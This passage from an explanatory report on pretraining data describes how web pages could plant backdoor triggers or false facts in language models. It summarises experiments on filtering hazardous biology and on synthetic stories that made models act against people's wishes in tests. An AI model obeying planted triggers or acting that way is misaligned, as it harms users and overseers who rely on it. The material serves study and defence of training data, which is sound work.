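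A spammer also has no reason to create a trigger. Spammers choose keywords to match as many searches as possible, and the text around them varies from page to page. Even so, spam could create something like a trigger by accident. The name of a gambling site might appear almost only on spam pages, always among other gambling phrases. A model that happens to produce the name may then continue with more gambling spam, as GPT-5-series models sometimes have. This would be a nuisance, but writing spam is far less serious than obeying a harmful request.

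Someone who wanted to plant a backdoor could easily publish enough pages to do it, since one hijacked site can hold thousands. Corpus builders therefore have a reason to look for unusual phrases that recur with the same continuation, even when the pages containing them are a tiny part of the corpus and each page seems harmless on its own.

Planting false facts may be harder than planting a trigger. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to further reduce their filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. In the last stage of training, they added biology papers that a language model had rewritten to include false information, some of it subtle and some obvious. These papers gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on them often raised scores on the hazardous biology test. The team suspects that the papers were too inconsistent with each other for the model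 to learn a coherent false account. The papers may also have taught it enough about the subject to guess better. A spammer who repeats one false claim across many pages could have more success than this experiment suggests.

### Text about AI itself

Descriptions of AI systems in web text may affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of such text. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems acting against people's wishes made the models noticeably more likely to do the same in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the misalignment score, which measures this behaviour, from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

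In both this test and the 4chan experiment, bad examples made the pretrained model worse. After later correction, the model trained on 4chan data was better than the one trained on clean data, but some of the harm from the stories about AI remained. The 4chan corrections targeted toxicity directly, and toxic language may be easier to isolate and suppress than an idea of what an AI system would do. The tests are too different to tell whether this explains the results, but they do show that "models need to see bad examples" is not a safe general rule.

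The 45% and 9% come from deliberately adding a large amount of synthetic text, so they don't measure the effect of the AI stories already in an ordinary crawl. None of the filters described here targets text about AI, so they probably keep or remove it according to its style. A clear essay about why AI might deceive people should score well with a classifier that favours explanations, while a forum argument on the same subject might not. Hazard filters for biology or hacking would remove neither. A builder could measure each filter's effect by sampling pages about AI before and after filtering and comparing how many describe AI systems behaving badly.
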